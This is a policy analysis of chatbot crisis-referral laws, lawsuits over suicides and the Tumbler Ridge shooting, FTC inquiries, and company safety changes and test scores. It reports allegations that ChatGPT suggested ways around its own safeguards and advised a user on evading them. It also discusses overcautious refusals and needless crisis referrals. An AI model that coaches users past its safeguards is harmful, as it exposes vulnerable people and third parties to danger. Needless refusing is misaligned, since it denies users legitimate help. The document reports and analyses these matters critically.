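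In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines allege that these messages failed to protect him because he could get past the safeguards with a simple pretext that ChatGPT had suggested. If both accounts are accurate, ChatGPT gave Adam more than 100 referrals of the kind California's law now requires, and he still died. His case can't show whether referrals help other people, but it does show that a company can send many referrals and still have to defend the rest of the conversation in court.

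The Raines also asked the court to require ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discussed methods of self-harm or suicide, refuse to answer questions about such methods without exception, and notify parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards in 2024 by replacing an instruction to refuse with guidance to keep talking, let users feel heard and offer crisis resources.

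On paper, that guidance resembles substantive care. The Raines object that in practice it kept a suicidal teenager talking to a machine. They may be right about their son, but a cautious lawyer could conclude from the complaint that ending the conversation is the safest design. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ending it may harm a user in crisis, and the user would find that harm hard to prove in court.

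Later plaintiffs also blame the product's design. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a 2026 suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. In December 2026, it was still an open question whether chatbot makers owe a duty of care to their users or to people those users might hurt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

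### Tumbler Ridge

The largest group of cases concerns OpenAI's decision not to report a user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits. Staff reviewed the conversations and discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account and told no one. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

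On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) reported 27 wounded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

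A first lawsuit was under way by 11 March (Medicine Hat News, 2026). Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Their complaints blame the model GPT-4o in particular (Michigan Public, 2026). On 2 September, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also filed suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September.

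The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. Bond reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September suits add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The dispute matters for incentives because a company that weighed a difficult case and got it wrong has a much better defence than one that ignored its own experts to avoid bad publicity.

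OpenAI has also defended ChatGPT's replies, telling the court that the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These totals have the same weakness as California's count of referrals. They don't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered, or whether it did anything different after recommending help hundreds of times. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards.

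OpenAI disputes the claim that its updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to obtain. It says that Van Rootselaar complained about the new version after a series of safer replies and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This supports OpenAI's claim that the updates had an effect. It also suggests that a user may leave a careful chatbot for a less careful one. A lawsuit against one company can't prevent that, but a statute that binds every operator at least leaves fewer such chatbots to choose from.

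These exchanges came months after the ban, so they were presumably on the second account. If so, ChatGPT was refusing her requests and recommending help on an account that OpenAI's investigators had not connected with the banned one. The ban was a form of avoidance. OpenAI cut off a user it considered dangerous without getting her help or warning anyone, and she soon returned.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, ordered most of the conversations released on 3 December. In the ruling, she called ChatGPT's responses to a self-identified minor "struggling with mental health issues" a central issue, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The cases may therefore depend as much on the quality of hundreds of replies as on the failure to make one phone call.

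### The duty to warn police

The province's eight claims match the first eight in an earlier complaint by the educational assistant's family, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province wants to recover the public costs of the attack, such as policing, health care and a new school. It also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

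The province first claims that OpenAI negligently failed to warn law enforcement. To win, it must show that OpenAI had a duty to act, failed to act with reasonable care, and caused the losses through that failure. The province relies on the duty that *Tarasoff* placed on psychotherapists. As Sharma notes, no court has applied that duty to an AI company.

OpenAI replies that it is not in the position of a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has a reasonable point about the relationship, since a therapist examines a patient over time and can adjust the treatment, while OpenAI runs a service for hundreds of millions of people and employs no clinicians to treat them. However, the plaintiffs allege that, in addition to an automated flag, trained investigators read the conversations, judged the threat credible and wanted to call the police. If that is true, the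 investigators had made much the same judgement that a therapist is legally required to make. The plaintiffs still have to show that the user had threatened people whom OpenAI could have identified.

Causation may be harder to prove. The province argues in the complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). But the call would have come eight months before the attack, and nobody knows how the police would have responded. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist did call the police, but they let the patient go, and he later killed someone.

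The court may never answer these questions. In September OpenAI asked it to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses, police and schools are. In a separate motion, made public in less redacted form on 7 December, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to notify law enforcement. If the cases move to Canada, a court there might apply different law, leaving the question under California law open.

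OpenAI says it worries about over-enforcement, meaning police involvement in the lives of users who pose no danger. The company says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Kwon told NPR that OpenAI's teams try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

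The worry is well founded for automated alarms. Planned attacks are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, so an even larger share of the alarms about them would be false. But the argument is weaker once trained people have read the conversations and judged the threat credible, because their review should have removed most of the false alarms.

A lower threshold for reporting violence could also affect suicidal users. Van Rootselaar killed herself, and people in despair sometimes talk about hurting both themselves and others. An operator that fears another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge might report many such conversations, including some from people who were a danger only to themselves and whom an armed police visit could harm most.

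### When a safety promise creates a duty

The province also claims negligent undertaking. Generally, someone with no duty to help may do nothing, but if they take on a protective task, they must do it with reasonable care. Under American common law, the plaintiff must normally also show that the careless performance increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victim, or that someone suffered harm because people relied on the defendant to do the task.

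British Columbia alleges that OpenAI publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats and then did it carelessly. Taking on a task can create a liability that would not otherwise exist. For example, a neighbour who never offers to watch a swimming pool is usually not liable if a child gets into difficulty, but one who promises to watch it and then leaves may well be, because the parents would otherwise have stayed.

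Sharma identifies reliance by the authorities or the public as the untested element, and it looks like a real weakness in the province's case. The RCMP presumably did not rely on OpenAI to detect school shooters, and few parents in Tumbler Ridge are likely to have known that the company had a policy on the subject. OpenAI's blog post about notifying law enforcement appeared in April 2026, after the shooting, so the province needs an earlier promise. The province could instead argue that OpenAI increased the danger, perhaps through a ban that was easy to evade, but then it must show that the ban left people less safe than if OpenAI had done nothing.

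Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a California state court, uses the same theory in its claim for negligent undertaking. If courts accept the theory, injured users could enforce a published crisis protocol as a promise. California requires operators to publish such a protocol, and the theory would give them a reason to promise as little in it as the law allows.

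### Whether liability discourages detection

OpenAI is in more legal difficulty over Tumbler Ridge because it detected a problem and its staff read the user's conversations. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, and a company might conclude that it would be legally safer not to monitor users' conversations.

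An invented example shows when that conclusion would be right. Suppose a user is planning an attack that would lead to $20 million in damages, and reporting such users to the police would prevent one in four of these attacks. The company can choose not to monitor for threats, or it can monitor, find this user, and either stay silent or report them.

| What the company does | Chance of losing in court if the attack happens | Expected damages |
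|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 5% | $1 million |
| Flags the user and tells nobody | 50% | $10 million |
| Flags the user and tells the police | 5% | $0.75 million |

Flagging a user and then not reporting them is by far the worst option for a company, so one that already monitors its users will tend to report more of them, including on weak evidence. The same liability can also lead a company to stop monitoring, because reporting saves it only $250,000 compared with not monitoring. If monitoring and needless reports cost more than that for each attacker found, a company that considers only its own costs will not monitor.

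A statutory duty to detect changes the first row, because failing to monitor would itself be a breach. The chance of losing might then rise from 5% to 40%, and expected damages from $1 million to $8 million. Monitoring and reporting would be cheaper than not monitoring unless they cost the company more than $7.25 million for each attacker it found. The best legal argument for a duty to detect is that a company could no longer protect itself by remaining ignorant.

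The existing laws only partly do this. New York's duty to detect does not cover plans to hurt other people, so it would not have applied to the threat in Tumbler Ridge. Even for suicidal thoughts, a standard of reasonable efforts may let a company use a cheap detector, and the company would have no record of noticing the remarks that the detector missed.

Ordinary liability also gives companies some reason to look for users in crisis. Garcia blames Character.AI for lacking the kind of detection system that the Raines say OpenAI had and ignored. A jury might well find that a popular app with no crisis detection is defectively designed, regardless of what the company knew about a particular child. The 5% in the table may therefore be too low for suicide cases, which are now so familiar that no large operator could claim to be surprised by one. It is more realistic for rare dangers such as a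 planned shooting. Companies also monitor conversations for other problems, including fraud and the sexual exploitation of children, so they can't just turn the monitoring software off.

None of these cases shows a company cutting back on detection because of a lawsuit. Such a decision would be hard to see from outside, because a company that stopped looking for users in crisis would produce fewer flags, internal debates and documents to find.

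### What the FTC has asked

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act lets the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, order companies to answer written questions for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. On 11 September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

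In its orders, the FTC asked how each company measures, tests and monitors negative effects before and after it releases a product, and what it does to reduce them, especially for children. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, inform users and parents about risks, enforce age limits and use what people tell a chatbot. The questions about monetisation go well beyond any referral statute. A company that earns more when a lonely teenager keeps talking to its companion app has a reason not to send that teenager to someone else, even if the app displays the hotline number every time.

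The FTC appears to have published no report on these chatbots by early December 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has lost interest. In an earlier section 6(b) study, of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, the FTC (2025) published a staff report about a year after issuing the orders. Its study of social media and video services took nearly four years. Even without a report, the orders may have affected the companies that had to answer them, because a company that had never tested its chatbot for harm to children would have had to tell the FTC so.

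On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a wider AI investigation that it had opened that summer. Officials are examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have violated the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS News and ABC News. The agency was preparing requests for documents and executives' testimony, according to a CNBC story that Slashdot reposted as *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). Unlike a study alone, such an investigation can end in civil penalties. The FTC has not named the conduct it is examining, so there is no basis yet for treating the investigation as pressure for more crisis referrals.

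The FTC is looking into deceptive as well as unfair practices. This could affect crisis protocols, because a company deceives consumers if it advertises a protection that it doesn't provide. State attorneys general already make similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). An operator that calls its crisis detection "evidence-based" now has to consider that the FTC or a state attorney general might ask for the evidence.

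### What each kind of pressure rewards

Suppose our meal planner's remark was serious, and the person died a month later. An official enforcing a referral statute would ask whether the operator had a protocol and whether the chatbot showed the hotline number. A jury would read the whole month of conversations, already knowing that the person had died. The jurors could consider whether the chatbot asked about safety, returned to the subject after the user declined help, or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of other people.

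A lawsuit can therefore challenge parts of a reply for which no statute sets a standard, so it gives developers a stronger incentive to take care over what a chatbot says. But it gives them very little guidance. The Raines want a chatbot that ends the conversation, while Garcia's testimony describes one that should have urged her son to talk to a person. Developers can't tell in advance which design a jury would prefer, and settlements such as Garcia's leave no ruling to learn from. Some companies will respond to this uncertainty by building better systems, and others by excluding teenagers or adding a hotline number whenever a user sounds sad.

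In an FTC study, the agency asks a company to show that it tested its product and monitored what happened. This rewards documentation, which can improve care if the company acts on what it finds. But it can also reward a company for keeping extensive records on a mediocre chatbot.

The threat of lawsuits can discourage operators from documenting their chatbots' failures. Suppose an operator tests its chatbot on indirect remarks from users in crisis and finds that it misses half of them. The FTC might see the test as a sign of diligence, but in a lawsuit it would be evidence that the company knew about the problem. The safest response is to fix the problem quickly. If that would take a year, a lawyer might advise against running the test until the engineers are ready to make the fix. A law that requires the test, and lets the operator use a good result in its defence, would remove much of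 the temptation to delay testing.

The three kinds of pressure also affect different companies. OpenAI and Google are worth suing because they have money, and the FTC studies well-known firms. A small companion app with no assets has less to fear from a large judgment, since it can't pay one, and it may never hear from a federal agency. For such a company, a specific rule that a state attorney general can check quickly may be the only pressure that has much effect.

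## What companies changed, and when

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI have all announced changes to how they handle users in crisis. The dates show which laws and lawsuits could have prompted each change, but not what caused it, because companies decide on changes well before announcing them.

| Change | Date | What came shortly before | Referral duty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI limits sexual dialogue with minors | October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day | None |
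| OpenAI announces routing of distressed users to other models | 2 September 2025 | The Raines' lawsuit, August | None |
| OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model | 3 October 2025 | FTC orders, 11 September | None |
| Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | 29 October 2025 | More lawsuits; California's law signed 13 October | None until 5 November |
| Anthropic describes its crisis banner | 18 December 2025 | New York's duty, 5 November | New York |
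| OpenAI loosens its criteria for telling police | "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | Unclear | None that covers violence to others |
| OpenAI launches Trusted Contact | 7 May 2026 | Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, 29 April | New York and California, but neither requires this |

Companies announced the first four changes before any referral duty took effect, each soon after a lawsuit or an FTC order. Litigation therefore seems to have put pressure on companies before the referral duties did. But SB 243 had been before California's legislature since at least March 2025, so companies also had time to prepare for it.

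Even a change made on the day of a lawsuit may not have been prompted by the filing. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, Character.AI introduced its first limits for minors on the day Garcia sued. Such a system takes more than a day to build, so the company had presumably started work earlier, perhaps because it expected the suit.

### OpenAI's changes in autumn 2025

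In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes produced content that it should have blocked. The company said that a classifier, a program that scores text for risk, had underestimated how serious some content was. It said it was "tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should." This change could be defensive design or an ordinary repair. The thresholds control what ChatGPT blocks, which is separate from when it gives a hotline number.

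On 2 September OpenAI announced plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Unlike a hotline notice, which only adds a phone number, routing can improve the whole reply. A false alarm does little harm because the user just gets a slower answer from a more careful model, so OpenAI can reasonably set a low threshold for routing.

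OpenAI released the updated default model on 3 October. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, asked outside experts to review them, trained the model on them, and graded the model's replies against them. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm, including one from an OpenAI addendum to the model's safety report.

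| Measure | Compared with | Result | Reduction in bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5, August version | 77% acceptable, then 91% | 61% |
| Automated test on suicidal intent | GPT-5, August version | 87.4% acceptable, then 93.3% | 47% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | GPT-4o, an older model | | 52% |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August version | | 65% |

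All four measures show a large improvement, and the clinicians' ratings make it hard to dismiss. The automated scores are weaker evidence because OpenAI used the same guides to train and grade the model. A high score shows that the model learned to follow the guides, but the guides could be wrong. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies, so many of the conversations had no settled right answer.

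The table also can't show whether ChatGPT became too quick to refer users, because every row concerns conversations about suicide or self-harm and none counts crisis notices in other conversations. In the addendum's tests, OpenAI explains, language models mainly check replies for content that the company's policies forbid, so a chatbot that answered a novelist's plot question with only a hotline number would pass.

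In the same October account, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It doesn't say how many there are or whether it corrected the estimates for them. If half the users behind the 0.15% were false alarms and the system missed nobody, the true share would be 0.075%. But the system must miss some people, and the 0.15% excludes anyone who gives only an implicit sign, as our meal planner did. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

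### Scores that rise and fall without a new law

OpenAI now publishes self-harm scores with many of its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from 6 August, compares several versions of ChatGPT's default model on two tests. One test uses difficult examples from real conversations. In the other, a simulated user holds a long conversation and adapts to the chatbot's replies. The scores are the share of replies that broke no safety policy.

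| Model | Difficult examples | Long simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |

In the simulated conversations, the failure rate fell from 14.8% in May to 3.3% in June, then tripled to 9.9% in August. OpenAI acknowledged that the August increase was statistically significant but released the model anyway, reporting that bad replies had not increased in experiments with real users. It said it would investigate why the two results differed. Conversations about suicide are so rare that such an experiment needs a great many users to detect a change.

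The referral duties in New York and California did not change between May and August. If scores can move by more than ten points without a new duty, comparing one model from before a law with one from after it would give only weak evidence of the law's effect. OpenAI ran these tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so real users may have seen fewer failures.

Some of OpenAI's newer work takes false alarms seriously. In a 2026 post, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation "without overreacting in ordinary conversations." This addresses the weakness that Peart and colleagues found with scattered cues. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. This seems to reflect better judgement, since a model that was only more cautious would have refused more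 harmless requests. But fewer refusals don't necessarily mean fewer unnecessary referrals, because a chatbot can answer a harmless question and still attach a crisis notice.

### Anthropic's crisis banner

Anthropic uses a separate program for crisis referrals on Claude.ai. In December 2025, it described a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs that a user might benefit from support. If the model finds any, a banner offers crisis services from ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. Claude still writes its own reply. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice favours this kind of separation.

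The banner also appears for some people Anthropic doesn't believe are at risk. According to the company's published protocol, these include users who ask how to help someone else in distress and users whose fiction centres on suicide, so the banner is meant to appear for our novelist. Anthropic says on its help page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it.

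Whatever the motive, this policy is probably right for users, since they can dismiss the banner and keep talking. According to the page, their choice doesn't affect their account, and Anthropic doesn't send their conversations to helplines.

After a user sees the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours, so a novelist writing about suicide doesn't get a notice after every paragraph. But if someone mentions suicide at noon and again at one o'clock, any second referral has to come from Claude's own reply. Because California counts notices rather than people, the pause will also make Anthropic's published total lower than it would be for an operator that repeats its notice.

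The banner can also lead users to a tool for making a safety plan, which is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the tool, which is anonymous and takes about five minutes. New York's and California's laws don't require anything like it, so offering it is some evidence that the company cares about users and isn't only trying to comply.

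### Claude with and without its instructions

The December post also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky test messages, compared with 97.2% for the earlier Opus 4.1, and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. The difference was larger in longer conversations, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Opus 4.1 in 56%. For those conversations, graders also check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing." Few published tests penalise excessive referral as this one does, but its single score doesn't show whether the remaining failures came from too much referral or too little.

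Anthropic also tested whether Claude could correct earlier mistakes in a conversation. It had newer models continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, sometimes badly, as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the month New York's duty began, so it had presumably done most of the training before the duty took effect.

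By June 2026, Anthropic had reported some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude is given before a conversation on Claude.ai. The results for Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, show how much these instructions matter.

| Suicide and self-harm tests, Claude Fable 5.1 | Without a system prompt | With Claude.ai's system prompt |
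|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single risky requests | 99.3% | 100% |
| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0% | 0.45% |
| Longer conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% | 94% |

With the instructions, Claude handled far more of the long conversations well, but it refused about one harmless request in 220. Most people would accept that trade, provided refusals are that rare outside the test. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also measured without a system prompt, scored 86%, well above the 60% here. The two scores may not be comparable, because Anthropic revises its tests between releases.

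A business that builds its own chatbot on Claude doesn't automatically get Claude.ai's instructions, though Anthropic encourages such businesses to add comparable safeguards. Hawaii and Georgia exempt the model's supplier, so the firm with the legal duty there may start with the weaker version of Claude, the one without those instructions. A small firm could improve its chatbot considerably by writing better instructions, without training a model.

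Anthropic's reviewers also described behaviour that the scores don't measure. The new model asked users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 did, and it avoided promising that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. But it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Those replies still directed users towards human support, so a count of referrals would record them as successes. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions that partly corrected the model's weaknesses.

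Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also found mixed results. It reported that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, even if they tried to change the subject, but often misjudged when to give information, when to listen and when to refer.

### What Anthropic's protocol commits it to

Anthropic's published crisis protocol doesn't mention SB 243, but it covers the law's three subjects of suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm. It describes in some detail which conversations lead to a banner and where the banner sends people, but is much vaguer about how well these measures work.

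Anthropic writes in its protocol that automated systems in its consumer app identify users who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, and that it regularly evaluates these systems. It doesn't give their sensitivity, specificity or threshold there. It mentions in-house expertise, outside partners and "evidence-based frameworks", but doesn't name a framework. Anthropic may well have a method that would meet Colorado's proposed definition, but the protocol doesn't include enough detail to tell.

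The protocol doesn't include a false-alarm rate either. Anthropic's tests on harmless requests don't supply one, because they count refusals, and a different program produces the banner. OpenAI's published tests have the same limitation. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of either company's crisis notices reach people at risk, or whether that share has changed since the laws took effect.

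Anthropic writes that it designed Claude to follow up by remaining supportive and encouraging users to seek human help. It doesn't commit Claude to asking about safety after the first reply, or to asking why someone has declined a referral. It mentions internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user, but doesn't say whether staff would ever contact the police or a relative.

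This vagueness is also legally safer if courts accept the theory of negligent undertaking. California's law doesn't require anything more specific, so a company that published its error rates would take on a risk that its competitors could avoid by keeping theirs private.

### Alerts to parents, friends and police

OpenAI's alerts to third parties go beyond what New York and California require. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. In May 2026, the company extended these alerts to adults who choose a trusted contact, as *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains. The launch came eight days after the first Tumbler Ridge families sued in federal court. OpenAI had already announced plans for trusted contacts in September 2025, so the lawsuits didn't prompt the idea, though they may have affected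 the timing.

OpenAI tries to have a person review each possible alert to a trusted contact within an hour. Though quick for human review, that is slow for someone in immediate danger, so the user still needs a crisis line in the meantime. The company acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing, but its announcement gives no error rate. Its reviewers must produce something close to one, because in deciding whether to send an alert they also judge whether the automated alarm was right. Publishing the share of alarms they uphold would tell outsiders a good deal about the alarms' accuracy without revealing any conversation.

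Existing products may also shape the laws. OpenAI took part in the negotiations over Adam's Law, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). When the law passed, ChatGPT already had parental alerts and hotline messages, the two responses to imminent danger that the law accepts. If OpenAI changes little in response, it may be because the law largely describes its existing product.

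OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police, which concern violence to others, have changed more clearly. The company had warned that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the Raines' law firm, Edelson.

OpenAI explained the change in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that it had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account it banned in June 2025. The company had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago" because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to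 the police under the new criteria.

If this account is accurate, OpenAI lowered its threshold before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so neither the shooting nor the lawsuits over it can explain the original change. They may explain the letter's further commitments, which include a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds for violence. The claim about the June account is hard to test, because any company would want to say it would now catch a known killer. A better test would be to apply the new criteria to many old cases and count how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer to the police. O'Leary promised transparency about reports to law enforcement, but the letter doesn't include such a count.

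### Character.AI's exclusion of teenagers

Character.AI responded to many of the same pressures by barring users under 18 from its main product, open-ended chat with its characters. It announced on 29 October 2025 that the ban would take effect by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that the company would gradually reduce. It also announced a new age-checking system and promised teenagers other ways to use its characters, such as making videos and stories.

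Character.AI said it banned users under 18 in response to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it "wasn't a very hard decision," according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*.

The ban is avoidance, but the referral laws are probably not the main reason for it. New York's and California's duties to refer protect adults too, so Character.AI still needed a crisis protocol after excluding minors. The ban did reduce the risk of another lawsuit like Garcia's. It may also have been the right decision for many teenagers, if the company could not make open-ended companionship safe for them. The ban depends on age checks, because a teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult product. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)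 reports praise from child safety advocates, but also doubts about how the company would verify ages.

WDEF quotes one teenager who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available, and another who cried for days over the ban. Researchers who studied young users argue in Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* that the ban also ended creative and playful uses that had little to do with companionship. Character.AI seems to have recognised that a sudden stop could hurt the most attached users. Sherwood News reported that the company gave some of its heaviest teenage users several more weeks of hour-long chats.

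The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes banned users moving to smaller, uncensored apps, many of them run by a single developer. These apps had weak age checks, and their developers could read private conversations. It isn't clear how many of Character.AI's teenagers moved to them and how many stopped using companion chatbots, which makes the ban hard to judge. Character.AI's count of referrals would not include a teenager in crisis on one of these apps, so the company's figures could improve even as that teenager's situation got worse.

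Anthropic excludes minors from Claude.ai. If a user reveals that they are under 18, its systems flag the account for review, and the company disables the account once it has confirmed the user's age. A 16-year-old who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts therefore has a reason to hide their age, even though that information would help Claude respond well.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) uses Character.AI's record to argue for a legal duty of care in place of voluntary commitments. Such a duty would give companies less freedom to decide how much protection to offer. But if it applied only to companies that admit minors, larger companies would have another reason to exclude minors. The duty would protect teenagers who then moved to small apps only if regulators also enforced it against those apps.

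## What tests of chatbots show about referral and over-triggering

Researchers outside the companies have tested chatbots by playing users in crisis and grading the replies. They have measured missed cases in some detail but have studied needless referrals much less.

### Companion apps refer least

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six users, from a 13-year-old girl to an elderly widow. Each user either had suicidal thoughts without a plan ("ideation") or was explicitly planning suicide. The simulated users talked to Replika, three characters on Character.AI, and four general assistants (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3).

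| Conversations with at least one crisis referral | Ideation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 5.4% | 17.9% |
| General assistants | 82.9% | 96.7% |

At the ideation stage, the companion apps gave a referral in about 13 of 240 conversations, and the general assistants did so in about 199 of 240. These figures don't include encouragement to turn to friends or family, which the researchers counted separately.

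Legislators wrote the referral laws with companion apps in mind, and one California committee used Replika as its example. But these apps refer users far less often than the general assistants, which the laws may not cover. Poor detection explains little of the gap, since the three Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62–88% of conversations at the ideation stage. They also listened without judgement fairly often, about 60% as often as the general assistants.

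The apps' operators may fear interrupting users more than they fear lawsuits, as suggested earlier, or the laws may not have applied to these conversations. Liao and colleagues collected their data between May and July 2026, when New York's and California's duties were already in force, but they don't say which country they opened the apps from. Most of them work for a Singapore government agency, and their simulated users mix English with Singlish. An operator may run its crisis protocol only for American users. The researchers evidently weren't testing compliance, since they write that no mandatory safety standards for companion chatbots exist, overlooking both states' laws.

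The apps may also have shown crisis notices that the researchers didn't count. A language model graded what the chatbot said in each turn, which might not have included a banner beside the conversation. For these reasons, the 5.4% is not evidence that Character.AI or Replika broke the law. Anyone with a California account could check whether they did by repeating the conversations.

Six experts checked whether the definitions of good and bad behaviour made sense, but not whether the language model applied them correctly when grading. Still, grading errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 77 percentage points.

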